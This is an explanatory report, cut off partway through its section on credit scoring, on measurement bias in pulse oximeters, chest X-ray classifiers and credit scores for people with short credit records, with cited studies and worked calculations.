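The clip shines red light (660 nanometres) and infrared light (940 nanometres) through the finger to a detector. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs far more red light than haemoglobin with oxygen, while for infrared light the difference is smaller and runs the other way. Each heartbeat pushes a little extra arterial blood into the finger, so the light at the detector dips. The device divides the dip by the steady light level at each wavelength, then divides one result by the other:

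R = (red dip ÷ steady red) ÷ (infrared dip ÷ steady infrared)

The less oxygen there is in the blood, the higher R is. A common textbook approximation is

saturation ≈ 110 − 25 × R

If the dip is 1.2% of the red light and 2% of the infrared, R is 0.6 and the reading is 95%. If R is 0.8, the reading is 90%.

Tissue scatters light in ways that are hard to calculate, so manufacturers find the real curve by experiment. They give healthy volunteers air with less and less oxygen, compare R with the volunteers' blood oxygen saturation, and fit a curve to the results. The device then applies that curve to everyone. Laboratories check finished devices in much the same way. According to Open Critical Care's *Oxygen FAQ*, they hold a volunteer's saturation steady for 30 to 60 seconds, then take two arterial blood samples half a minute apart. They may also warm the volunteer's hands to improve blood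 flow. Undark reports that manufacturers still seem to calibrate and test their devices mostly on people with light skin.

### How skin and blood flow shift the reading

Skin pigment affects the reading because the lamps in most oximeters emit a narrow band of wavelengths. With a single pure wavelength, skin that blocked half of the red light would halve both the dip and the steady level, and R would stay the same. But melanin blocks the shorter wavelengths in the band more than the longer ones, so the red light that gets through dark skin has a slightly longer average wavelength. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less of that light, which makes R too low and the reading too high. A fall in R of 0.06 adds 1.5 points to the reading.

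If this explanation is right, the error should grow as oxygen saturation falls, because it depends on the haemoglobin that has lost its oxygen. Laboratory studies cited in *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* did find the largest overestimates in dark-skinned volunteers at saturations below 80%. Researchers still disagree on exactly how skin affects the reading, and on why it affects only some devices.

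Weak blood flow makes the dip smaller, so the same disturbance changes the reading more. Suppose stray light or movement adds 0.02 percentage points to the red dip. If the red and infrared dips are 1.2% and 2%, the reading falls by 0.25 points. If they are 0.18% and 0.3%, it falls by about 1.7 points. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), gives 0.3% as an example of weak flow. Seriously ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers because of low blood pressure or the drugs that treat it, but healthy volunteers with warm hands do not.

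### Hidden hypoxaemia

Laboratory researchers had reported by 2005 that pulse oximeters overestimated oxygen saturation in dark-skinned volunteers, but the issue drew wide attention only in 2020, when researchers at the University of Michigan published a short letter about hospital patients. They compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes, looking for "hidden" hypoxaemia, which is low blood oxygen despite an acceptable-looking reading. They defined this as a reading of 92–96% when the true saturation was below 88%.

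Among patients receiving oxygen at the university's hospital in 2020, pulse oximeters missed hypoxaemia in 88 of 749 such readings from Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 from white patients (3.6%). In intensive care units at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015, the rates were 17.0% and 6.2%. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* later found the same pattern in the general wards of American veterans' hospitals.

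These percentages give the share of reassuring readings that were wrong, not the false negative rate, so they could be higher for Black patients simply because hypoxaemia was more common among them. *Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry* (2023) lists other weaknesses of such studies. Blood samples and readings may not match in time, and recorded race is a poor proxy for skin colour.

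A large English study, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), avoided most of these problems. It tested five fingertip models that the National Health Service had lent to COVID-19 patients at home. The researchers took 11,018 paired measurements from 903 intensive-care patients and measured skin colour with an instrument. At the same true saturation, readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a patient with typical dark skin than for one with typical light skin.

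That small shift had a large effect on missed cases. The health service had told patients at home to seek help at a reading of 94% or lower. Depending on the oximeter model, the share of patients with a true saturation of 92% or lower who had a reading above 94% ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. Light-skinned patients got more false alarms. The patients in the study were much sicker than the people who use these devices at home, and Martin and colleagues warn that poor circulation may have affected the results.

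Average error can be misleading. In EquiOx, an American study of critically ill adults, oximeters usually read too low. MIMS's *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance* gives the average error as −2.4 points for white patients and −1.5 for Black patients, so the average reading was closer to the true value for Black patients. But readings that were too high, which are the dangerous kind, were more common in patients with dark skin. Across all patients, the American College of Cardiology (2025) reports that 20% of observations were too high.

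### Delayed treatment

An error of a point or two matters most when treatment depends on a threshold. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* describes a study of 1,216 COVID-19 patients in which Fawzy and colleagues found that oximeters overestimated saturation in Asian, Black and Hispanic patients compared with white patients. According to MedTech Dive, the same research linked these errors to delays in recognising that Black and Hispanic patients qualified for COVID-19 treatment. Other researchers found that Black patients were less likely to get dexamethasone, a potentially life-saving steroid, though prescribing gaps can have many causes besides the oximeter.

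The overall harm from these errors is less certain. Patients with hidden hypoxaemia have worse outcomes than those without it, but they are short of oxygen and would probably do worse even if doctors knew. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found too few comparable studies for a firm conclusion about racial differences in harm.

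The errors can also pass into other software. ICCN's *We have been auditing the wrong layer* (2026) describes an experiment in which Martins and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models to predict deaths, one with oximeter readings and the other with blood measurements. Among patients whose oximeters read at least 3 points too high, the model with blood measurements identified 63% of deaths, compared with 59% for the model with oximeter readings. Checking the training data for missing groups would not reveal this problem, because the affected patients are in the data, but with inaccurate readings.

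### How a biased device passes

The main test of an oximeter is its root-mean-square error, or Arms. For n pairs of readings and blood measurements,

Arms = √[sum of (reading − true saturation)² ÷ n]

The square of this number equals the square of the average error plus the square of the standard deviation of the errors. The number therefore combines systematic overestimates with random scatter, and it pools the results for all participants. The FDA's 2013 guidance set the limit at 3% for most devices, while the 2017 standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) allows 4%.

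Suppose that a device's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points in everyone, but average 0 on light skin and +2.5 on dark skin. Its Arms is 2.0% on light skin. On dark skin it is

√(2.5² + 2²) ≈ 3.2%

which is over the FDA's limit. But the manufacturer tests eight people with light skin and two with dark skin, taking the same number of readings from each:

√(0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 3.2²) ≈ 2.3%

The device passes, and would fail only if more than 80% of the participants had dark skin. Suppose two patients both have a true saturation of 90%, and a nurse gives oxygen whenever the reading is below 92%. If the errors follow a bell curve, the light-skinned patient goes without oxygen 16% of the time and the dark-skinned patient 60% of the time.

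Martin and colleagues found the same weakness in real devices. The Arms came mostly from random scatter and did not vary consistently with skin tone, even where false negative rates differed several-fold. Passing with healthy volunteers is also a poor guide to performance in patients, for whom the Arms in EquiOx was 3.9%.

### Thirty-four devices

Hughes, Chen and colleagues compared 34 oximeters on healthy adults in *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025). They lowered the volunteers' saturation in steps to 70%, and at least a quarter of the participants in each test had dark skin. With groups of 24 participants, the number of devices that passed depended heavily on the rules:

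| Standard | Devices that passed, of 34 |
|---|---|
| ISO 2017 (Arms up to 4%) | 28 |
| FDA 2013 (Arms up to 3%) | 22 |
| Expected ISO revision (Arms and a limit on differences by skin colour) | 21 |
| Expected FDA revision (similar, but stricter) | 1 |

Eleven devices read higher on dark skin than on light skin, by a median of 1.42 points according to ICCN. The other 23 showed no such bias, although there were too few participants to rule out a small one. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* pooled nine studies of one device and found a significant difference only at saturations of 70–80%, where it was 0.28 points. High readings on dark skin are therefore avoidable when measuring oxygen with light, and a hospital can reduce them by choosing its devices carefully. The clinical studies rarely help with that choice, since most combined readings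 from several manufacturers' products.

Hughes and colleagues also simulated different selections of participants and found that 18 of the 34 devices could pass or fail depending on who took part. Small groups make this likely. Suppose a device reads 1 point higher on dark skin, and its average error varies between people with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. In a test with 6 dark-skinned and 18 light-skinned participants, the measured difference would exceed 1.5 points about 24% of the time. The manufacturer, which may run the test itself, could get a favourable result by chance or repeat the test.

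### Guidance without much force

The FDA's 2013 guidance recommended testing at least ten healthy adults, of whom at least two or 15%, whichever was larger, should be "darkly pigmented", a term it did not define. According to Sleep Review, Ferryman and colleagues searched 767 FDA clearance documents for words about race, ethnicity or skin colour. Such words appeared in 4.1% of documents from before the guidance, 13.8% from 2013 to 2015, and 25% from 2016 onwards. Doctors cannot rely on unreported tests, but these figures measure only reporting, because a manufacturer might test a diverse group without mentioning it.

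Laboratories also need a way of deciding whose skin is dark. The Fitzpatrick scale sorts skin into six types and dates from research on sunburn. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* found that testers using it often classed people as dark whose skin an instrument measured as lighter. A manufacturer could therefore meet the 2013 recommendation without testing anyone with very dark skin. The Monk Skin Tone scale has ten standard colours, but a person still has to choose the closest match. The individual typology angle (ITA) avoids this by using an instrument to measure lightness (L*) and yellowness (b*):

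ITA = arctan[(L* − 50) ÷ b*]

Skin with a lightness of 65 and a yellowness of 15 has an ITA of 45°, which counts as light. With a lightness of 30 and the same yellowness, the angle is −53°, which counts as dark because it is below −30°.

The FDA's draft of January 2025 recommends at least 150 healthy participants, with at least a quarter in each of three groups on the Monk scale and at least half of the darkest group having an ITA of −50° or lower. The overall Arms must be below 3%. The average error must differ between skin tones by less than 3.5 points at saturations of 70–85%, and by less than 1.5 points above 85%. Manufacturers have to show this with statistical confidence, which is hard with 24 people and partly explains why only one device passed in the comparison.

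Industry groups called the figure of 150 participants arbitrary. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders*, reports that they wanted the FDA to follow the planned ISO standard of 24 participants, and warned that too few laboratories could run such large studies. Lipnick, Ehie and colleagues, in a critique that Medical Brief reprinted as *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, also feared higher prices and a smaller market, and suggested letting the sample size depend on the device. Their concern about access is serious, but 24 participants are too few to judge many devices reliably. In the example above, using 150 participants in the same proportions would cut the chance of a measured difference above 1.5 points from 24% to about 4%.

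Other critics find the draft too lenient. Martin and colleagues point out that a difference of 1.5 points, about the largest they saw, came with large differences in missed cases. In the nurse example, a difference that size would raise the share of missed cases from 16% to 40%. Lipnick and colleagues object that manufacturers may still warm participants' hands, which could hide differences between skin tones, and that as few as 12.5% of participants need to have skin that an instrument would class as dark. The draft also leaves out oximeters sold for fitness or aviation, although people buy them to decide whether to see a doctor.

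The draft is not yet final. In October 2026 the FDA listed finishing it among its second-tier priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final version will not be legally binding.

### Redesigned devices

Manufacturers have started to change their products anyway. In 2026 the FDA cleared a Medtronic Nellcor system with a new processor, and Medtronic says the system exceeds the draft's requirements across all skin tones. In July 2026 Philips announced clearance for a clip with improved optics. According to MedTech Dive, Philips reports an Arms of 1.6% and a difference in accuracy of less than 0.5% between light and dark skin. The clip would be a large improvement on most devices in the 34-device comparison if it performs as well in hospitals, but these figures come from the company's own laboratory tests.

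A more fundamental change would be to use lamps that each emit a single wavelength, so that the effect of melanin cancels out as it should in theory. Researchers who modelled the optics estimated in 2026 that an oximeter unaffected by melanin would reduce the risk of hidden hypoxaemia by 83% in Black patients and by 65% in white patients, whose skin also contains melanin.

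## Chest X-ray classifiers that miss disease in some patients

Chest X-ray classifiers estimate from an image how likely a patient is to have pneumonia, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or some other condition. There is no check on them as good as the blood test used to check a pulse oximeter, because the diagnosis treated as correct is usually whatever a radiologist wrote in a report. Several studies have found that the classifiers miss disease more often in women, younger people and Black patients, but researchers disagree about how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the data used to test them.

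### How a network learns from labelled X-rays

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations containing millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A typical X-ray network has 121 layers. It takes in the brightness of every pixel and puts out 14 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each of 14 conditions. During training, a formula called the loss compares each output p with the image's label y, which is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not:

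loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

If a patient has pneumonia, the loss is about 0.11 when the network's output is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The training program adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average loss over a batch of a few dozen images, then repeats this with the next batch, going through the whole collection many times.

Because the program minimises an average, a large gain for a few patients can lose out to a small gain for many. Suppose a minority group supplies 5% of the images, and some change to the weights would halve its loss from 0.60 to 0.30 but raise everyone else's from 0.30 to 0.32. The average would change by

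0.05 × (−0.30) + 0.95 × 0.02 = +0.004

This is an increase, so training would favour the old weights.

The conflict disappears if the network can tell the groups apart and treat them differently. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, write the probability of a diagnosis y given an image x as a sum over the groups a:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, a) × p(a | x)

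Suppose 80% of majority patients with a faint shadow on their X-ray have the disease, compared with only 30% of minority patients with the same shadow, and nine in ten patients with the shadow belong to the majority. If nothing in the image reveals the patient's group, the best estimate of the chance of disease is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% for everyone, which is far too high for the minority. If the image reveals the group, the network can learn to estimate 80% for majority patients and 30% for minority patients.

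Jones and Glocker trained networks to identify patients' demographic groups from chest X-rays in two public collections. The AUC, another name for the C-statistic used in the lung studies, was about 0.98 for sex, 0.94 for white versus non-white patients and 0.93 for patients over versus under 60. A large network can therefore learn a separate rule for each group if it has enough correctly labelled examples.

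### Early evidence

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) varied the share of women in the training images from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points, while keeping the number of images and the number of cases of each disease the same. Models trained only on men did worse on women, and models trained only on women did worse on men. Even when the under-represented sex made up 25% of the images, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. But models trained on a balanced set did about as well on each sex as models trained only on that sex.

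Much of the research relies on three American collections: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford and ChestX-ray14 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Women account for between 41% and 48% of their images. The experiment's last result suggests that an imbalance this mild should do little harm, which limits how much a shortage of women can explain in practice.

Yet in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found a gap when they trained models on each collection and on all three together (707,626 images in total). They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with at least one of the listed conditions whom the model labels "no finding", meaning that the image shows none of them. This is a false negative rate for disease in general. In the Boston data it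 was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes.

Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher rates of missed disease. The model missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women, and most often in patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. But the smallest combined groups did not consistently have the highest rates, so small numbers alone do not explain the pattern.

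In the NIH collection, by contrast, the classifier missed disease most often in men and in people over 80, but few of the test patients were that old. The NIH hospital also admits only people with illnesses that its researchers are studying, so its patients are unlike those of an ordinary hospital.

The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. A model that was simply less accurate for these patients would make more of both kinds of error, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the classifiers were selectively underdiagnosing them. But the same pattern appears whenever a model gives one group lower scores overall, and lower scores are sometimes justified.

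### Base rates and wrong labels

Suppose an X-ray shows a pattern that is four times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones, whatever their age. If half of the older patients are sick, an older patient with this pattern has 4 to 1 odds of disease, or an 80% chance. If a fifth of the younger patients are sick, a younger patient with the same pattern has 1 to 1 odds, or a 50% chance. A model that calculates these probabilities correctly and flags patients above 60% will flag the older patient and clear the younger one. The model is perfectly calibrated for both age groups but misses a larger share of the sick younger patients.

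The choice of measure can reverse which group seems worse off. Suppose a model screens 1,000 young people, 200 of them sick, and 1,000 older people, 500 of them sick. It misses 30% of the sick young people and 20% of the sick older people, and correctly clears 90% of the healthy young people and 80% of the healthy older people. Of the 780 young people it clears, 60 are sick, or 8%. Of the 500 older people it clears, 100 are sick, or 20%. The model is more likely to miss disease in a sick young person, even though its all-clears are more reliable for young people overall. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this reversal in their data, where an all-clear was more often correct for women and younger people.

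In a reply to the 2021 study, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) argued that the study's design could not show whether the gaps came from a biased model or from differences between the groups in make-up, disease rates or labelling. One way to check is to change the training data and see whether the gaps change. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, researchers did this by running the Boston and Stanford models on each other hospital's patients. The gaps between groups stayed largely the same, which suggests that they came from the mix of patients in the test sets.

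*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) also supports the reply where race is concerned. At a fixed threshold, the model wrongly cleared more Black patients than white patients, but its AUC and calibration did not differ significantly between the two groups. However, every model had a much lower AUC for older people. Some researchers now remove differences in disease rates before they compare groups. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) does this by rebalancing the test set.

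Rebalancing can't correct wrong labels. Software produced most of the labels in these collections by searching radiologists' reports for key words, and it often misreads the reports. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a report that the software labelled as pneumonia although the radiologist had found nothing "to suggest pneumonia". They asked two radiologists to check 120 images from each of two collections. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels, and with 15% to 45% of the pneumonia labels. At least one radiologist disputed 70 labels in the Stanford sample, and the original report supported the radiologist in 64 of those cases. The sample contained equal numbers of images for each of six labels, so the error rate in the whole collection may be different.

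Label errors can hide a gap between groups as well as create one. If doctors overlook a disease more often in women, some sick women will be labelled healthy, and a model that repeats the mistake will be scored as correct. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that an unfair model may show no gap when the test images come from the same source as the training images.

Chest X-ray classifiers are especially vulnerable to label errors in one group because the images reveal so much about the patient. Jones and Glocker relabelled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained models on the altered data, and tested them with correct labels. With skin and eye images that revealed little about group membership, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the model applied what it had learned from the correctly labelled group to everyone. The mislabelled group lost more accuracy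 as the groups became easier to tell apart, because a network that can learn a separate rule for a minority can also learn the errors in that minority's labels. Groups were among the easiest to tell apart in chest X-rays.

### An expert-level model against radiologists

Some newer models are trained without these labels. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, mainly studied CheXzero, which learned from the Boston X-rays and their written reports. To diagnose pneumonia, the model measures whether an image is closer to the sentence "The patient has pneumonia" or to "The patient has no pneumonia". Training without labels might avoid some human labelling errors, but the model still learns from what radiologists wrote.

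Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 Stanford images, using other radiologists' labels as the correct answers. The model matched or outperformed the three radiologists overall, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 on three conditions. But its rates of missed disease differed more than theirs between men and women, Black and white patients, and old and young patients. The difference was larger still between white men and Black women.

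This comparison addresses part of the objection about test sets, because the radiologists read the same images and the labels did not come from software. But only about 5% of the Stanford collection comes from Black patients, so a test set with the same mix would include about 36 of their images, and far fewer with any one disease. Also, if the radiologists who set the correct answers tend to miss the same things as the three who took the test, the comparison will understate the human gaps.

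On the much larger Boston collection, CheXzero missed disease more often in women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40. Its miss rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. Disease rates also differed between the groups, so Bernhardt and colleagues' objection still applies.

Yang and colleagues examined 48 findings that the model detected reasonably well in PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays. The share of cases it missed differed between the sexes by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of the findings, and between the youngest adults and people over 80 by more than 20 points for 45. Some of these figures must depend on very few patients. For example, breathing tubes in the windpipe appeared in 163 images, and the model missed every case in one of the two age groups and none in the other.

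The model also encoded patients' characteristics. Using its internal representation of 480 images, a simple classifier trained for the task could identify Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while radiologists without such training did little better than guess. Yang and colleagues suggest that this information may drive the gaps, but the finding doesn't prove it, since a model can encode a patient's race without using it in a diagnosis.

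Training without labels had no consistent advantage. On the Boston data, a conventional model trained on labels had almost the same AUC as the model trained without them (0.84 compared with 0.85), but larger gaps between groups. On the four outside collections, the conventional model generally had smaller gaps.

### Errors by age and sex

Rafferty and Rajan trained a network on each of several chest X-ray collections and measured its errors by age and sex on other patients from the same source. The table gives each group's balanced error, with its share of the images in brackets. Balanced error is the average of the false positive and false negative rates, so guessing scores 50%.

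| Group | Stanford | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 32% (34%) | 25% (45%) | 26% (53%) |
| Men | 23% (66%) | 17% (55%) | 23% (47%) |
| Under 40 | 47% (19%) | 49% (32%) | 47% (6%) |
| 40 to 64 | 18% (49%) | 19% (56%) | 24% (31%) |
| 65 and over | 36% (32%) | 49% (12%) | 27% (63%) |

Rafferty and Rajan's figures fit poorly with their explanation that performance "aligns closely" with each group's share of the data. The model made more errors for women than for men even in PadChest, where women were the majority. It was barely better than guessing for people under 40, whether they supplied 6% of the images or 32%. In PadChest, it made fewer errors for people aged 40 to 64 than for people over 65, even though there were twice as many people over 65.

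Younger people also received many false alarms, whereas Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had found that young patients received too many all-clears. Younger people's average false positive rate was between 71% and 79%, while their false negative rate was only about 20%. The averages include five diseases and the label "no finding", for which a false positive means missed disease, but false positive rates this high are possible only if false alarms for the diseases were very common. The two teams chose their images, labels and thresholds differently, and those choices can evidently determine which kind of error a group suffers.

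The paper's exact figures call for some caution. On the NIH collection, it reports a false positive rate for the same type of network of 22% for men and 32% for women but 12% overall, when the overall rate should lie between the two. Its results across hospitals are also unusually bad. Networks trained in Boston fell to an AUC of about 0.5 to 0.6 on Stanford patients, whereas in the earlier swap a Boston model detecting "no finding" at Stanford lost at most 0.02 in any group. Differences in how the teams prepared the images may explain part of this gap.

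### When the best model on average is the worst for many

Models can lose accuracy at a new hospital because they have learned features of the old one. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to identify which of four collections an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right, probably because scanners, image processing and printed markers differ. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis (2026) gives the example of a model that learns to associate an irrelevant marking on one hospital's X-rays with a certain disease. The model may then miss the disease at a hospital that doesn't use the marking.

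The models that did best in one setting usually also did best, on average, in another, so many researchers believed that such false clues were rare in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the average can hide the opposite pattern. They trained thousands of models on data from one setting and tested them in a second, then used OODSelect, a program that searches for unlabelled groups, to find cases in the second setting for which the ranking reversed. In some standard tests, more than half of the cases from the second setting belonged to a subset on which models that were more accurate in the first setting tended to be less accurate.

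Jarvis reports that for chest X-rays, some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second. This is arithmetically possible even if the same model has the best average. Suppose model A is right about 80% of the patients in a large subset and 96% of the rest, while model B is right about 82% and 80%. If the large subset contains three-quarters of the patients, the averages are

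A: 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 96% = 84%

B: 0.75 × 82% + 0.25 × 80% = 81.5%

A hospital that chose by the average would buy A, although B is better for three patients in four. The example also shows that a model that ranks worst on a subset can still be right about most of those patients.

OODSelect looks for patients who produce the reversal, so the size of a subset is weak evidence by itself. The subsets also made medical sense, which is stronger evidence. Models with better overall results did worse on patients with diseases of the lung's lining or an enlarged heart or central chest. The researchers also set aside the images that models most often got wrong, so that they would not mistake difficult cases for the effect of a false clue. The people harmed share a disease or a type of image, and an evaluation by age, sex and race could overlook them completely.

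### Detectors that learn only from "healthy" images

An anomaly detector learns what healthy images look like and scores each new image by how far it departs from them. It needs no examples of disease, so in principle it can detect rare conditions that a classifier has never seen. But it compares every image with an idealised norm, so anything unusual raises the score, including a healthy body of a kind that was scarce in the training set.

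The "healthy" images in the X-ray collections may not all show healthy people. They come from hospital patients labelled "no finding", and in Rafferty and Rajan's audit each radiologist disagreed with 15% to 25% of those labels.

Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, measured how the make-up of the healthy set affects the errors. Using the three American collections, they varied the share of women, older people or Black patients from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of images the same. Half of each group in the test sets was sick, so disease rates did not differ between groups. They trained 1,560 models.

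Meissen and colleagues had to adapt the usual measure, AUC, because shifting every score in a group by the same amount changes the group's false alarms but not its AUC, as with the lung scores. At each threshold, they calculated the share of all sick patients whom the model detected and the share of one group's healthy members whom it flagged. The resulting score is higher when the group gets fewer false alarms at the same overall detection rate.

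A group's score rose linearly with its share of the healthy set. For sex and age, a straight line between the results at 0% and 100% predicted those in between to within about 0.006. Increasing a group's share from 0% to 100% raised the score by 0.089 on average for women and by 0.050 for men. The effect of race was weaker, especially for white patients.

Balancing the healthy set between groups removed any significant difference in scores only for race. With a balanced set, the score in the NIH collection was still 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women, and in Boston it was 0.73 for people up to 31 and 0.63 for people over 60. Equal scores for men and women required a healthy set that was 70% female for Stanford and 80% female for Boston. In the NIH collection, the fairest mix contained no men.

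The average slopes show why the NIH gap was hard to close. Changing the training data from half women to only women should raise the score for women by about 0.045 and lower the score for men by about 0.025. That would close only 0.07 of the 0.11 gap, and more than a third of the reduction would come from making the detector worse for men. Meissen and colleagues suspect that some groups are harder for these models to represent, although label errors could also contribute.

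Belonging to two disadvantaged groups again made results worse. With the Boston hospital's natural mix of patients, the gap between men and women was 0.085 among older people and 0.042 among younger ones, and older women fared worst.

In other kinds of scan, bias also depends on the choice of method. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) reports that every detector tested was more likely to mark normal tissue as abnormal in older people. The bias was generally smaller in the more accurate detectors, and age did not affect how well they outlined tumours. *How do deep-learning models generalize across populations* compared anomaly scores for African American and white patients in a study of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. One method gave the two groups clearly different scores, and a balanced training set reduced the differences. Another method showed no obvious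 difference, whichever group it was trained on.

### Research models and clinical products

These experiments tested research models, most of them trained on public collections, so a hospital cannot use their error rates to predict how a commercial product will perform. The manufacturer may have used other images, better labels or a different threshold. Many research models also work with much less detail than a radiologist sees. CheXzero shrinks each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, and the anomaly detectors used 128 by 128. Small signs of disease can blur at these sizes.

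In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested a published research model on Stanford patients. They set the threshold so that the model flagged 20% of people without the condition in question overall. They then measured the share of true cases found minus the false positive rate. Compared with the average across groups, the result was about 7% lower for women on "no finding" and about 11% lower for Black patients on fluid around the lungs. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a 2026 review, uses these research results to illustrate bias in clinical practice.

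If a product had a similar gap, the harm would depend on how the hospital used the product. If the program sorts the queue, a sick patient whom it wrongly clears waits longer for a doctor. If a radiologist reads every image promptly anyway, the radiologist may catch the mistake. Regulators could ask for error rates by group before a product goes on sale, but Larrazabal and colleagues noted in 2020 that the FDA's guidelines for computer-aided detection did not explicitly mention sex among the characteristics to be used in describing the test population.

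A product that moves to a new hospital with the same threshold may miss more disease, or raise more false alarms, than it did among the first hospital's patients. Rafferty and Rajan kept each model's threshold fixed in their tests because, they say, hospitals can rarely reset it.

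## Credit scores for people with short credit records

A credit score predicts whether a borrower will fall seriously behind on a loan, and the lender eventually learns whether the prediction was right. The prediction depends on the person's past borrowing. Millions of people have borrowed little or nothing, so their scores are less reliable or they have no score.

### From a credit record to a number

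American lenders report their customers' balances and payments to credit bureaus, companies that keep a file on each borrower. To build a score, developers take files from a past date and look up who defaulted in the following two years. Default usually means being at least 90 days late with a payment. They then fit a model that predicts these defaults from the files. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, list the five main components of a score: number of accounts, length of the record, past defaults, use of available credit, and mix of loan types. US law bars the models from using race or sex, and developers leave out income for regulatory reasons.

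In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) built two typical models from the credit bureau Equifax's files. They began with 457 variables, which a selection program cut to roughly 100. The older kind, logistic regression, works like a points table in which each characteristic adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The newer kind, a machine-learning method called XGBoost, builds many small decision trees in sequence and fits each one mainly to the borrowers the earlier trees predicted badly.

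The last step converts the model's estimate into a three-digit number, which normally rises with the logarithm of the odds of repayment. Suppose that 600 stands for odds of 15 to 1 and that every 20 points double the odds. Then

score = 600 + 20 × log₂(odds ÷ 15)

A borrower with 60 to 1 odds of repaying gets a score of 640, which means a default risk of about 1.6%. A score of 600 means a risk of about 6%.

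The reference population for a credit score is people who have already borrowed, so the norm is idealised in that it is based on people with well-documented credit histories.

### Millions without a score

Some American adults have no credit file, and officials call them "credit invisible". Others have a thin file, with too few accounts or too little payment history for a reliable score, or a stale file with no recent activity.

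In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, estimated that 25.9 million adults, or 11.0%, had no credit file in December 2010. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) cut that figure to 13.5 million, or 5.8%. The original data had omitted people whose files contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was* attributes the omission to a credit bureau that left these files out of its submissions. A smaller error had lowered the original estimate, because the CFPB counted files that contained only lenders' inquiries.

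The estimate was fragile because the CFPB had calculated it by subtracting the number of files from the number of adults in the census. The two numbers were so close that about 6% more files was enough to nearly halve the difference.

The correction raised the share of adults with a score only slightly, from 80.7% to 81.6%. Most of the people no longer counted as "invisible" had a file that the scoring model could not use. By December 2020, according to Kambara, 7.0 million adults (2.7%) had no file and about 25 million (9.8%) had a file but no score. Adding to existing files could therefore reach more people than creating new ones. Kambara leaves the breakdown by group to later work, so it is unclear which groups benefited from the improvement since 2010.

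### How a short record pulls a score towards the average

People with thin files who do get a score have a different problem. Each item in a credit record is unreliable evidence, since a careful person may miss a payment while in hospital and a careless one may get through a year without trouble. The fewer items a record has, the more the best estimate relies on the average borrower.

Suppose that true creditworthiness has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that each observation equals the borrower's true value plus random noise with a variance of 4. The noise in the average of n observations then has a variance of 4/n. The best estimate keeps only the part of a borrower's distance from the mean that is likely to be real, which is the fraction

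1 ÷ (1 + 4/n)

The fraction is 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.83, with 20 observations and 1 ÷ 3 with two. A borrower whose true value is 1.5 above the mean therefore has an expected score of 1.25 with a long record, but only 0.5 with a short one. For a borrower 1.5 below the mean, the expected scores are −1.25 and −0.5.

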